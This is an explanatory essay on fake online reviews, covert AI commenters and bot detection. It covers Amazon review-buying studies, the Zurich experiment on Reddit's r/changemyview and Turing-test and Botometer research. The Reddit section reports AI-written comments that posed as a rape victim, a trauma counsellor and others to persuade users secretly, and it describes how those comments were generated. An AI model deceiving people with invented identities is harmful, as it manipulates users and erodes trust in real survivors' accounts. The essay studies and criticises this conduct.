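People can ignore calls from unknown numbers and still hear from friends, but shoppers who ignore strangers' reviews have little to go on except the seller's description. They keep reading reviews even though they know some are fake, which makes reviews a good test of whether people can discount a source and still use it. Most of the fakes in the studies below probably came from real people with something to gain, so the studies are better evidence about how people discount reviews than about whether they can spot bots.

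### Inflation that everyone expects

*Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) analyses what happens when firms pay to post anonymous praise of their own products and readers know that firms do this. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each extra star of quality that buyers believe in earns a seller $1,000 a month, and inflating a rating by m stars costs $1,000 × m². Going from 0.4 to 0.5 stars costs $90 and brings in $100, but going from 0.5 to 0.6 costs $110, so every seller stops at half a star, at a total cost of $250.

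Buyers can work this out too, so when they see a rating of 4.5, they subtract 0.5 and correctly conclude that the product deserves 4. Each seller has spent $250 without fooling anyone. But if one seller refuses to fake reviews, buyers read his honest 4.0 as 3.5, and he saves $250 but loses $500. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race". Firms would often be better off if nobody could fake reviews, but each would lose money by stopping alone.

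This is a problem for step 4 of the trust-erosion argument, which says that manipulation becomes less worthwhile once people discount it. The buyers in the example discount perfectly, yet faking is exactly as worthwhile as before, because raising the displayed rating by a tenth of a star still raises their estimate by a tenth of a star.

Faking earns sellers less only if buyers give ratings less weight. If buyers count only half of any difference between two ratings, the next tenth of a star is worth $50 instead of $100, and sellers stop inflating at a quarter of a star. In general, if a star is worth v, buyers give ratings a weight w, and inflating a rating by m stars costs k × m², sellers choose m = wv/(2k). A lower w reduces faking, but it also hurts good sellers, since at half weight a 4-star product seems only half a star better than a 3-star one. Doubling k, and so the cost of faking,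 would also halve the inflation, and buyers could still give differences between ratings full weight.

Naive buyers, who take ratings at face value, don't change how much sellers fake in this example, because an extra tenth of a star impresses them as much as it impresses everyone else. But they overrate every product by half a star. If more than half of all buyers are naive, sellers as a group profit from the fraud, earning more than the $250 it costs each of them. Using a more elaborate model, *Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) finds that fake reviews blend in with real ones and persuade people, and that making more consumers aware of them affects naive and aware consumers in opposite ways.

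### When ratings stay informative

Subtracting half a star works because every seller in the example inflates by the same amount. Suppose instead that two products deserve 3 and 4 stars, that their sellers may inflate by different amounts, and that luck shifts each rating by half a star or so (a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5). The chance that the worse product ends up with the higher rating then depends on who fakes more:

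| Inflation of the 3-star product | Inflation of the 4-star product | Expected gap between the ratings | Chance that the worse product shows the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |

Dellarocas shows that manipulation makes a forum more informative if better firms do more of it, as in the second row, and less informative if worse firms do. Better firms might fake more if each additional star brings in more sales than the last. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) considers this plausible on a site like Amazon, where ratings affect a product's place in the search results. In the model in *Promotional Chat on the Internet* (Mayzlin, 2006), however, firms spend more on promoting their inferior products, although online word of mouth remains persuasive. The five-star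 scale also gives worse firms more to gain from faking, because a product that deserves 4.8 stars can gain only 0.2.

Buyers also can't tell which sellers fake their reviews. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, describe a buyer who averages over the two possibilities. Suppose a product shows 4.6 stars, 40% of products with that rating have bought fake reviews, and the products with fake reviews deserve 3.6. The buyer should expect 0.4 × 3.6 + 0.6 × 4.6 = 4.2 stars. That estimate is right on average, but it still gives the sellers who cheat 0.6 stars more than they deserve and the honest sellers 0.4 less.

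### Hotels and restaurants

Researchers can rarely tell for certain which reviews are fake, so early studies looked for the patterns that faking should leave. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Faking was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor. Mayzlin and her colleagues argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains the most from faking, and that a branded chain hotel whose owner has several gains the least.

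The hotels with the most to gain from fake reviews had a larger share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than other hotels did. Their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor. Neither hotel quality nor differences between the sites' users explain this pattern well, because a bad hotel should get bad reviews on both sites and a difference in users should affect all hotels. The neighbours' bad reviews are especially hard to explain without sabotage.

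Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. Restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to have suspicious positive ones, according to a report by WAER (2013), a radio station, on an early version of the study. Restaurants with more local competition also attracted suspicious negative reviews, and chains, which depend less on Yelp, cheated less. This is some evidence for the bad case, in which worse businesses fake more. But it relies on Yelp's filter, which presumably misses some fakes and hides some honest reviews, false positives that readers never see.

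### What happened when Amazon sellers bought reviews

He and his co-authors identified Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews by having research assistants join the private Facebook groups where those sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants recorded about 1,500 products. A typical recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review and got a full refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a commission, on average $6.24. In 2020 the researchers found around 23 such groups on a typical day, with about 16,000 members each. New groups kept appearing as Facebook deleted old ones.

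The paper's arithmetic suggests why sellers of worse products might fake more reviews. If a $25 product costs $15 to make, one fake review costs the seller about $19 after the refund, sales tax and fees. Each genuine sale earns the seller $8, so the review has to bring in 2.4 extra sales to pay for itself. If the product costs $20 to make, perhaps because it's better, a fake review costs about $24, a sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

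After sellers began buying reviews, their products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The rating returned to roughly its old level within two to four weeks, but sales stayed higher for longer. When the buying stopped, sales fell, ratings ended up lower than when it had started, and a growing share of new reviews gave one star. Two months after the buying stopped, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star for products that had been on Amazon for under 60 days when it began. Good new products that only needed help getting started should have received a smaller share of one-star ratings.

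One-star reviews rose partly because unhappy customers made up a larger share of reviewers once the paid ones left. That shift doesn't explain why ratings ended up below their starting level, but sellers may already have inflated that level through earlier campaigns.

Sellers often cut prices and advertised more while they were buying fake reviews, so it is hard to isolate the fakes' effect on sales. But in March 2020, Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Seventy-four products happened to start recruiting reviewers around then, and they gained few or no extra reviews. Their sales rank worsened by about 22%, while the rank of products that recruited at other times improved by about 16%. The fake reviews themselves therefore raised sales, according to He and colleagues.

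These data also give an unusually clear measure of the lag. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, and mostly seems to have picked the right ones. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days and the average one for more than 100, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days and the average one 23. Most sellers had finished long before Amazon caught up with them. (Amazon may have blocked other fakes before anyone could read them, so these figures cover only those that got through.)

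Customers also corrected the ratings by warning others in one-star reviews. But each of these reviews came from someone who had already bought a disappointing product. People who bought before this correction bore part of the loss, and competing sellers bore another part by losing customers to products with fake ratings. A one-star review doesn't compensate either group, and the seller keeps the money unless customers return the product. Products also kept much of their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after the recruiting stopped.

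### Knowing the share of fakes but not which ones

Shoppers have a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews are. In July 2023, Gandhi and his co-authors asked 401 people how many of 100 random Amazon products had sellers who bought fake reviews. The average answer was 31 and the median 26, both higher than the 19% of products in the researchers' data. But people underestimated the share of fake reviews on those products, guessing 38% when the researchers estimated 47%.

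They were much worse at judging particular products. The researchers showed each person ten Amazon pages and asked how likely it was that each product had bought reviews. The average answer was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them. In a second survey of 100 people, participants could also read a sample of the reviews, and did so 86% of the time. Reading the sample didn't help. Those who did gave 35.2% for products with bought reviews and 34.8% for the others.

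The payments in the first survey gave participants a reason to exaggerate. Someone who answered x% earned x cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − x cents if it hadn't. A participant who thought the chance was 40% would have earned the most on average by answering 0%. This may have distorted the averages, but people who could tell the two groups of products apart should still have given them very different answers.

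What suspicion people had was misdirected. They were warier of high ratings, but UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that a high rating is a poor sign of manipulation, so this wariness hurts good, honest sellers. People paid little attention to the number of reviews, although a large number was one of the best signs that a rating was credible.

Platforms have better evidence than shoppers do. A seller who wants fake reviews has to buy them from a fairly small group of people, so the same reviewers keep turning up on the pages of unrelated products. Gandhi and his co-authors classified products with an algorithm that looks for this overlap. A shopper who reads one page at a time can't see it.

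### Whom the mistrust hurts

Gandhi and his co-authors then built a model of Amazon's market and simulated what would happen with and without fake reviews, and with and without mistrust. Sellers in the model can change their prices in response. These are the results from the 2024 draft:

| Scenario | Profits of sellers who buy fakes | Profits of honest sellers | Change in consumers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
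| No fakes, full trust | $13.5m | $86.7m | – |
| Fakes, full trust | $17.6m | $83.9m | −0.79% |
| No fakes, mistrust | $13.0m | $85.2m | +0.15% |
| Fakes and mistrust | $17.3m | $82.4m | −0.68% |

This is close to a direct test of step 4. With full trust, fake reviews raise the cheats' profits by about $4.1 million. Mistrust cuts that gain by roughly 8%, to about $3.7 million, so faking is still very profitable. Mistrust also costs honest sellers another $1.5 million. Each group loses just under 2% of its profits to mistrust, as one would expect if shoppers know that some sellers cheat but can't tell which ones.

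In this draft, consumers do slightly better with mistrust than without it. If buyers doubt that a high rating means much, sellers of good products can't charge as much extra for having one, and the lower prices make up for some bad choices. The August 2025 revision by Gandhi and colleagues finds that mistrust does harm consumers, though price competition offsets most of the harm. It also estimates a larger effect of fake reviews on sales. UCLA Anderson Review gives the new figures as a 27.2% rise in unit sales for sellers who buy fakes and a 4.4% fall for honest sellers.

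All of this depends on a model of how people shop, which assumes that they combine ratings and suspicions as a careful statistician would. Real shoppers might discount ratings less than they say in a survey, or stop using them altogether.

### Warnings and scepticism

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested actual choices in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. In February 2020, they had 10,000 people in Britain use an imitation of Amazon to pick one of five equally priced headphones, dashcams or cordless vacuum cleaners. Some participants later received the product they had picked, which gave people a reason to choose well. The consumer group Which? had tested the products and labelled one of the five a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants didn't see those labels.

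With honest reviews, about one person in ten chose the Don't Buy product. Inflating its rating to 4.8 stars raised that to about one in six, and adding fake written reviews raised it to more than one in five. The researchers estimated the combined harm from the inflated rating and fake reviews at around 12 cents per dollar spent.

In another version, the fake reviews were obviously careless. Some reviewers admitted that the seller had offered them money, and others praised a face cream on a page selling something else. These reviews had a similar effect to the more careful ones, so many people evidently didn't read them or didn't care.

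Scepticism did help. People who said they didn't trust customer reviews lost about 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who did, and the inflated stars had hardly any effect on them. The researchers didn't assign people to be sceptical, though, so sceptics may differ from other shoppers in ways that the statistical controls miss. Experience didn't seem to help. The fakes did more harm to frequent online shoppers, who also spent less time on the task. This is some evidence against the idea that people learn to discount fake reviews just by seeing a lot of them.

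One group saw a banner at the top of the page with a warning about fake reviews and advice not to rely on stars alone. The banner reduced the share who chose the Don't Buy product by 23% and the damage from fake reviews by about 44%. It worked about equally well across income and education levels. But the people it steered away from the Don't Buy product mostly chose a mediocre one instead, and the share who chose the Best Buy didn't change. The warning gave people a reason to doubt the product promoted by fake reviews, but no information about which product was good.

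A permanent banner might do less, because shoppers could stop noticing it and sellers could change their tactics. Knapp's model allows for strategic reviewers, which is one reason its predictions about awareness are less simple. Akesson and colleagues required everyone to choose a product, so they couldn't measure how many shoppers would have chosen none.

### What a "verified purchase" label checks

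Amazon marks a review as a "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. This formal check confirms the transaction, but it doesn't establish who the buyer is, whether he has other accounts, whether he opened the box, or whether the seller has since refunded him.

The reviewers from the Facebook groups had bought the products, so their reviews got Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. Sherry He and colleagues found the label on 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted and on 96% of those it left up. The label is therefore useless for spotting fakes among these products' reviews, and it may even do harm by reassuring readers. Photos and detailed text were no better as signs of honesty. Sellers had asked for both, and the deleted reviews had more photos and were about a fifth longer than the others.

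The label is more useful for making fake reviews expensive. In the example of the $25 product, a fake review costs the seller $19, nearly all of it from supplying a real product through a real sale. If anyone could post, a fake review might cost him a few cents. A purchase requirement also makes sabotage unattractive, because a seller has to pay a competitor's full price for every bad review. The researchers therefore expected few fake negative reviews on Amazon, unlike on TripAdvisor.

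Stronger identity checks would have done little about the Facebook groups. Sellers recruited people who lived in the United States and had already written other reviews. Most of them could presumably have proved that they were human, and each needed only one account. A personhood credential would hinder a seller who ran 500 accounts himself, but not one who paid 500 people to write reviews. Checking legal names might deter some of those people if they had reason to fear punishment.

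### AI-written reviews and AI summaries

Language models can write a convincing review for almost no money, but where a site requires a purchase, the purchase was always the main expense. AI should therefore matter most on sites that let anyone post. It probably hasn't made shoppers much worse at spotting fakes, because they were already bad at it. The fakes in the second survey by Gandhi and colleagues dated from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT, and even then, reading them didn't help people spot fakes.

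Platforms face many fake reviews. In 2024, Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews, Google did the same with 240 million reviews that broke its rules, and Trustpilot removed 4.5 million, or 7% of its total, according to figures that Digital Commerce 360 (2026) cites second-hand. These totals don't show how many fakes AI wrote or how many got through. Removals may also rise because there are more fakes or because detection has improved.

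AI has also changed how people read reviews. In a survey by the marketing company Omnisend, 47% of American consumers had used AI for product research or recommendations in the second half of 2025. Amazon and other platforms now display an AI-written summary of what customers think. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that these summaries lean towards the opinions in fake reviews, and that after they appeared, products with manipulated reviews improved significantly more in sales rank than their competitors did. The researchers couldn't be certain which reviews were fake, and another version of the paper, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, relies partly on credibility grades from a review-checking service called RateBud.

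If the finding is right, summaries make it harder to discount suspicious reviews. A shopper can ignore a gushing review with three photos, but once software has blended it with 200 others, she can only trust or distrust the whole summary.

### The American ban

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first case over paid fake reviews in February 2019, against a company that sold a weight-loss supplement on Amazon. In October 2024, a new FTC rule that bans buying and selling fake reviews took effect, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation. It covers reviews attributed to people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones, and payments that depend on a review being positive or negative, which sellers were offering on Facebook. In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

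The threat of a fine raises k, the cost of faking in the earlier example, without requiring buyers to become more suspicious. If a fake review brings in $50 of profit, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $52,000 fine would make it unprofitable on average. But it is hard to make the chance that high. Trademark records were found for the sellers of about 70% of the products in the study, and 84% of those sellers were in China, where an American agency will struggle to collect a fine. The groups followed in 2020 also carried roughly 13,000 requests for reviews a day, though many of these may have been duplicates.

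Honest sellers also won't recover everything they have lost if the ban works but shoppers don't notice. In the simulation with no fake reviews and lasting mistrust, they still earn 1.7% less than they would with full trust. UCLA Anderson Review reports that, of the policies in the study, removing fakes without convincing the public hurts Amazon's revenue most in the short run, because Amazon loses the extra sales that fakes bring in and gains no trust in return. The most profitable policy for Amazon would be to persuade shoppers that it polices reviews strictly, while removing only enough fakes to make that believable.

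## AI commenters that went unnoticed on Reddit's r/changemyview

Hardly anyone on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum with about 3.8 million subscribers, seems to have realised that some of the commenters arguing with them were AI. Posters state an opinion, invite strangers to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind, even partly. Participants read replies closely and answer them, so they should be more likely than most people to notice a bot.

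### Thirty-four accounts

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there, using 34 accounts. Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software picked new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about anything after 2023, and assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

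- Generic replies used only the post itself.
- Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned replies came from a model that the researchers had trained on earlier comments that won deltas.

For each post, the software wrote 16 candidate replies and ran a knockout tournament among them, with a language model as the judge. A researcher checked that the winning reply was harmless, and it was posted after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

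Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. In *META*, the forum's volunteer moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed comments written as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 43% claimed an identity in the first person, and 65% appealed to personal experience.

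The researchers objected to the word "bot" because a person reviewed and posted every comment, although software wrote every word under a false identity. A person could have passed a proof-of-humanity check for every account, but a limit of one account per person would have forced the team to find 34 people or use fewer accounts.

### How persuasive the comments were

The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that won a delta:

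| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing a poster's age and politics made almost no difference to how persuasive the replies were, so a manipulator could have skipped that work. Training on the forum's own successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive. This suggests the bots didn't need to specialise in the community's way of talking, which Scott Alexander had hoped chatbots would struggle to copy.

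The exact rates are doubtful. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded 583 that were later deleted. If posters who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, excluding those posts raised the bots' success rates, and the researchers don't explain whether they treated human replies the same way. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* (2025) reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment. That is a rate of 7.7%, less than half the best rates in the draft but still nearly three times the human rate. Deltas are also an imperfect measure, because a poster may award one for a good point and hold the same view the next day. Jaidka and Ahmed add that some users wondered whether all the posters who replied to the bots were human.

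The released comments aren't labeled by the three kinds of reply, so nobody outside the team can use them to settle these questions. The researchers gave up on publishing after a public outcry over experimenting on people without their consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The committee's advice wasn't binding. The text of the comments and the rough number of accounts are much more reliable than the persuasion rates.

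### Whether anyone suspected

The researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This is their own reading of the replies to their accounts. It also covers only what users posted, and the forum's rules gave them a reason not to post suspicions. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure users that discussing the fake accounts in that thread wouldn't break Rule 3. In an ordinary thread, someone with suspicions would have been safer telling the moderators or doing nothing.

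At least one user was suspicious. Logan MacGregor told the podcast Community Signal, in the episode *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, that he kept seeing one of the accounts in threads he took part in. He decided it was a bot, probably run by a foreign government, although its comments didn't quite fit that theory. He didn't report it. By the time the researchers came forward, he had become a moderator, and he felt bad about having done nothing. The researchers' claim could therefore be literally true and still exaggerate how completely the bots fooled people. But MacGregor told this story after learning which accounts were fake, and he may have remembered a vague doubt as a firm conclusion.

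Reddit's automatic spam filters did better than its users at catching the accounts. They "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34, so those accounts could still post but other people no longer saw their comments. It isn't clear how much they had posted by then. Reddit doesn't seem to have known that the accounts were part of an experiment, since its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of it only afterwards. The other 13 accounts were still active when the researchers handed over their list.

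### A lag that ended with a confession

The researchers told the moderators about the AI comments on 17 March 2025, about four months after the first ones appeared. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling users on 26 April, so most users found out more than five months after the first comments. Both groups knew only because someone told them. A manipulator who wasn't planning to publish the results would have had no reason to tell the moderators, so nobody can say how long the comments would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

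The accounts posted few comments for readers to notice, about 15 a day. MacGregor says the forum gets tens of thousands a day, so at most about one in 700 came from the experiment. The accounts also rarely posted twice in the same thread (the 1,532 archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads), so a reader would have had to look through an account's history to see a pattern.

Jaidka and Ahmed found appeals to some kind of authority in nearly all of the AI comments, and 75% cited outside sources. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human replies made no appeal to authority, though those replies came from other threads, so the comparison is rough. The bots also disagreed with the poster in 93% of comments, but disagreement is a poor way to identify them because the forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post.

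The low base rate also makes this case limited evidence about the trust-erosion argument, which assumes a platform where bots are common. If only one comment in 700 was fake, users would have been wrong to discount everything that strangers wrote. The true share was higher by an unknown amount, since MacGregor says the moderators were constantly shutting down other bots. Although the moderators dealt with bots regularly, they missed these 13 accounts.

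### Recognising a machine in conversation

Experiments can show whether people are better at spotting AI when they are looking for it. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one with 284 people, each of whom played eight five-minute rounds. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, judges took it for the human in 73% of games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

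Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it has seen less Finnish text and everyday Finnish speech differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. They could ask anything and had no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. That is no better than guessing, though with so few judges, the true success rate could be as high as two in three.

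Many judges went wrong because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and the model could write it too. The researchers scored each method from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing. Judging by language scored −0.35. Judging by memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14, and probing the known weaknesses of language models scored 0.29, although the 0.29 could be chance. Judges who asked about personal matters were less confident in their final answers, even though this method worked better than judging by language. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model was fluent in climbing slang but unconvincing about fear and training discipline.

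Telling bots from people is a little easier when reading a discussion from the outside, at least with older models. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed 203 people real Reddit conversations beside versions written by two models from 2024. People picked the real one 61% of the time overall, but only 56% of the time when the fake came from Llama 3 70B, Meta's freely available model. Longer threads didn't reliably help. The models were simply instructed to behave like Reddit users, so a more careful operator could presumably do better. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and people still sometimes took models for humans.

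All these tests are easier than spotting a fake comment on a real forum. In the two-way tests, the judges know that exactly one of the two is fake and can compare them directly. A reader of r/changemyview judges a single comment with no such comparison, and that comment is much less likely to be fake.

### Readers who are good at it

Some people can recognise AI text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines, had language models write 150 more with the same titles, and paid readers to label each article as human or AI and explain why. In the first round, four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles, but they also labelled about 52% of the human ones as AI. These four were nearly as confident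 as the experts, who frequently used language models for writing.

The experts were five people who often used language models for writing or editing. In the same round, they caught 93% of the AI articles on average and mistook about 3% of the human ones for AI. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once. They looked for formulaic structure, vaguely optimistic endings and words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant". The non-experts tended to take any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

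It's less clear that frequent chatbot use helps people spot AI in conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses Jones and Bergen's transcripts, reports that Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between how often people used chatbots and how well they told humans from AI. The two findings are compatible because chatting with a model is different from editing its prose every day, and a whole article contains more clues than a few short messages. Russell and colleagues make no claims about social media posts.

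Newer models may also have made the experts less accurate. OpenAI released o1-Pro during the study, and four of the five experts still did well on its articles. The fifth caught only 17% of them, and none of those written after the researchers told the model to write more like a human. This expert relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, much as the judges in Finland did. Voting as a group, the experts missed only one of 60 articles by o1-Pro. But all the models in the study date from 2024, and experts who look for particular words have to relearn them whenever models change. The Finnish test used a newer model but had ordinary people as judges, so it doesn't show whether experts would still succeed.

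Even expert accuracy would cause trouble on a forum with few bots. Suppose that r/changemyview gets 10,000 comments in a day, that 15 of them come from bots, and that readers do as well on comments as they did on articles:

| Reader | Bot comments caught | Human comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average non-expert | 8 or 9 | about 5,200 |
| Average expert | 14 | about 330 |

Only about 4% of the expert's accusations would be correct. The majority vote misclassified none of the 150 human articles as AI-written, but a true error rate of up to 2% could easily produce that result by chance. On the forum, 2% would mean 200 false accusations a day. Five experts would also have to read everything. Groups of volunteers are cheaper, but Elmas (2026) found in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* that one such community was right about images only 72% of the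 time.

### If people had been looking

Users of r/changemyview may not have been looking for bots, and there is a little evidence that people behave differently once they are on their guard. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a fact-checking bot that commented on YouTube from an account that openly described itself as AI. Its developers thought this had probably put some people off, and one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Covert bots carry no such label, though, and judges in Turing tests do badly despite being on their guard throughout.

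Awareness of bots could also help readers who can't recognise them, because those readers can still discount comments. This would matter little for some of what the Zurich accounts wrote, since an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it and readers can look up a cited study. But a stranger's story about being raped or working in a women's shelter is evidence only if it happened. A cautious reader would give such stories less weight, which would have weakened much of the bots' material.

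It would also have hurt real survivors and shelter workers, who can't prove their stories to strangers. Formal checks would do little for them, because neither proof of humanity nor a legal name shows that a story is true, and a rape victim may have good reasons to keep their name private.

### What happened afterwards

MacGregor described the users' reaction as "collective outrage". Users asked the moderators to name the accounts that Reddit had already closed, and asked how anyone could be sure the researchers were real. Most of the anger was directed at the researchers, and MacGregor removed a death threat against them. He regretted that the experts best placed to help with AI manipulation had lost people's trust.

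The researchers apologised and promised not to publish. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it would improve its detection. MacGregor called the apology a big first step towards resolving the matter. He had no solution to the larger problem, because anything that makes a forum harder for bots to enter also makes it harder for people to enter.

None of this shows whether users came to trust one another less. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a Cornell University researcher, asking whether people on the forum would still believe they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One commenter under the article expected to become "unpersuadable" if AI comments became common. Another had no doubt that the members of their small Reddit group about a 15-year-old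 video game were human, because the commenter knew many of them well. Someone replied that "reddit is basically 95% bots at this point" and that the commenter should double-check.

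## Whom Twitter users suspected of being bots, 2020 to 2023

People who suspect that an account is a bot usually leave no record of it. Logan MacGregor, for example, thought one of the Zurich accounts on Reddit was a bot but didn't report it. On Twitter, people could enter the name of a suspicious account into Botometer, a free website whose operators logged the queries. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, used the log to study whom people suspected, when, and what happened to the accounts.

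### What the log contains

Researchers at Indiana University launched Botometer in 2014. It calculated about a thousand features from an account's recent activity and connections, such as the timing of posts, and combined them into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more bot-like behavior. There was no official cut-off, but Elmas follows the convention of reading scores up to 0.2 as human-like and scores from 0.8 as bot-like.

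Between September 2020 and June 2023, Botometer received 250.8 million queries about 99.2 million accounts. Nearly all came from researchers and developers running software over long lists of accounts. To find the ordinary users, Elmas first removed anyone who had made more than 500 queries in a day. These 4,280 users had made 97.5% of the queries. Elmas then removed users who had made more than ten queries with a median gap of under ten seconds, because nobody reads a results page that fast. This removed another 76,201 users and 78% of the remaining queries.

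Elmas counted repeated queries by the same user about the same account on the same day as one check. This left 1,182,588 checks of 834,749 accounts, made by 138,933 users. About 85% of the accounts had only one check.

The log doesn't record why anyone made a check. Some people were probably curious about their own score, but self-checks would explain only about 12% of the total even if every user had checked their own account once. Slow scripts that look like people are harder to rule out. Without the rule about speed, the number of times that five or more users checked the same account on one day rises from 1,859 to 7,004. But the findings about which kinds of accounts people checked barely changed when Elmas tried other versions of the rules.

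### How accurate the suspicions were

If Botometer's scores are roughly right, most people who checked an account were not looking at an obvious bot. Nearly a third of the accounts scored 0.2 or less. Scores were higher for accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day:

| | All checked accounts | Accounts that five or more people checked on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 834,749 | 801 |
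| Median score at first check | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Scored 0.8 or more | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Suspended when Elmas looked in August 2026 | 12.9% (estimate from a sample) | 22.3% |

Twitter users seem to have detected bots collectively. Individual suspicions were mostly poor, but accounts that several people suspected at once were more bot-like and more likely to be suspended. After adjusting for the account's score, followers, number of tweets, political content and the date, Elmas found that the odds of suspension were 2.28 times as high for these 801 accounts (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 2.91). The adjustment barely changed this ratio, so the crowds may have noticed something that the score missed.

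Neither measure establishes which accounts were bots. Botometer is a classifier trained on accounts that researchers had labelled, so it can repeat their mistakes, and it becomes less reliable as bots change. Suspension is a separate judgement, but platforms also suspend people for abuse and miss some bots. The data also don't show that suspicion caused suspensions. Some people who checked an account may also have reported it, or the platform may have reacted to the same behaviour that made them suspicious.

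A single episode may also account for much of the difference. Between 12 and 15 January 2023, groups of 5 to 15 users checked 212 accounts, most of which had names like those Twitter generates automatically, ending in a long number. Elmas describes this as decentralised bot-hunting among near-identical accounts. The 212 accounts make up more than a quarter of the 801, and if most of them were spam, they would raise the group's suspension rate considerably.

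Bigger crowds weren't more accurate. Of the 91 accounts that at least ten people had checked in one day, 14.3% were suspended, close to the rate for checked accounts in general. Of the 52 that at least twelve people had checked, 9.6% were suspended. Elmas attributes this to small numbers, but large crowds may also gather around well-known people. The largest crowd, 217 users, checked Elon Musk's account, which scored 0.30. Of the ten accounts with the largest crowds, four scored 0.2 or less, including an academic's, and only two scored 0.8 or more.

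All these comparisons are between accounts that somebody checked. Without scores for unchecked accounts, we can't tell from a median of 0.35 whether people who suspected an account did better than random picking.

### Older, busier and more political accounts

The stereotypical bot is a new account with few followers and a string of digits in its name. People mostly checked a different kind of account, as a comparison with a sample of accounts that were tweeting at the time shows:

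| | Checked accounts | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Median followers | 591 | 154 |
| Median age | 1,418 days | 728 days |
| At most 30 days old | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| Median tweets ever posted | 6,461 | 3,993 |
| Automatically generated name | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tweeting mostly in English | 61.8% | 33.7% |

This may be partly because people can suspect only accounts they come across, and accounts with more followers reach more people. Accounts were also more likely than usual to tweet on the day someone checked them, so people often seem to have reacted to something the account had just done.

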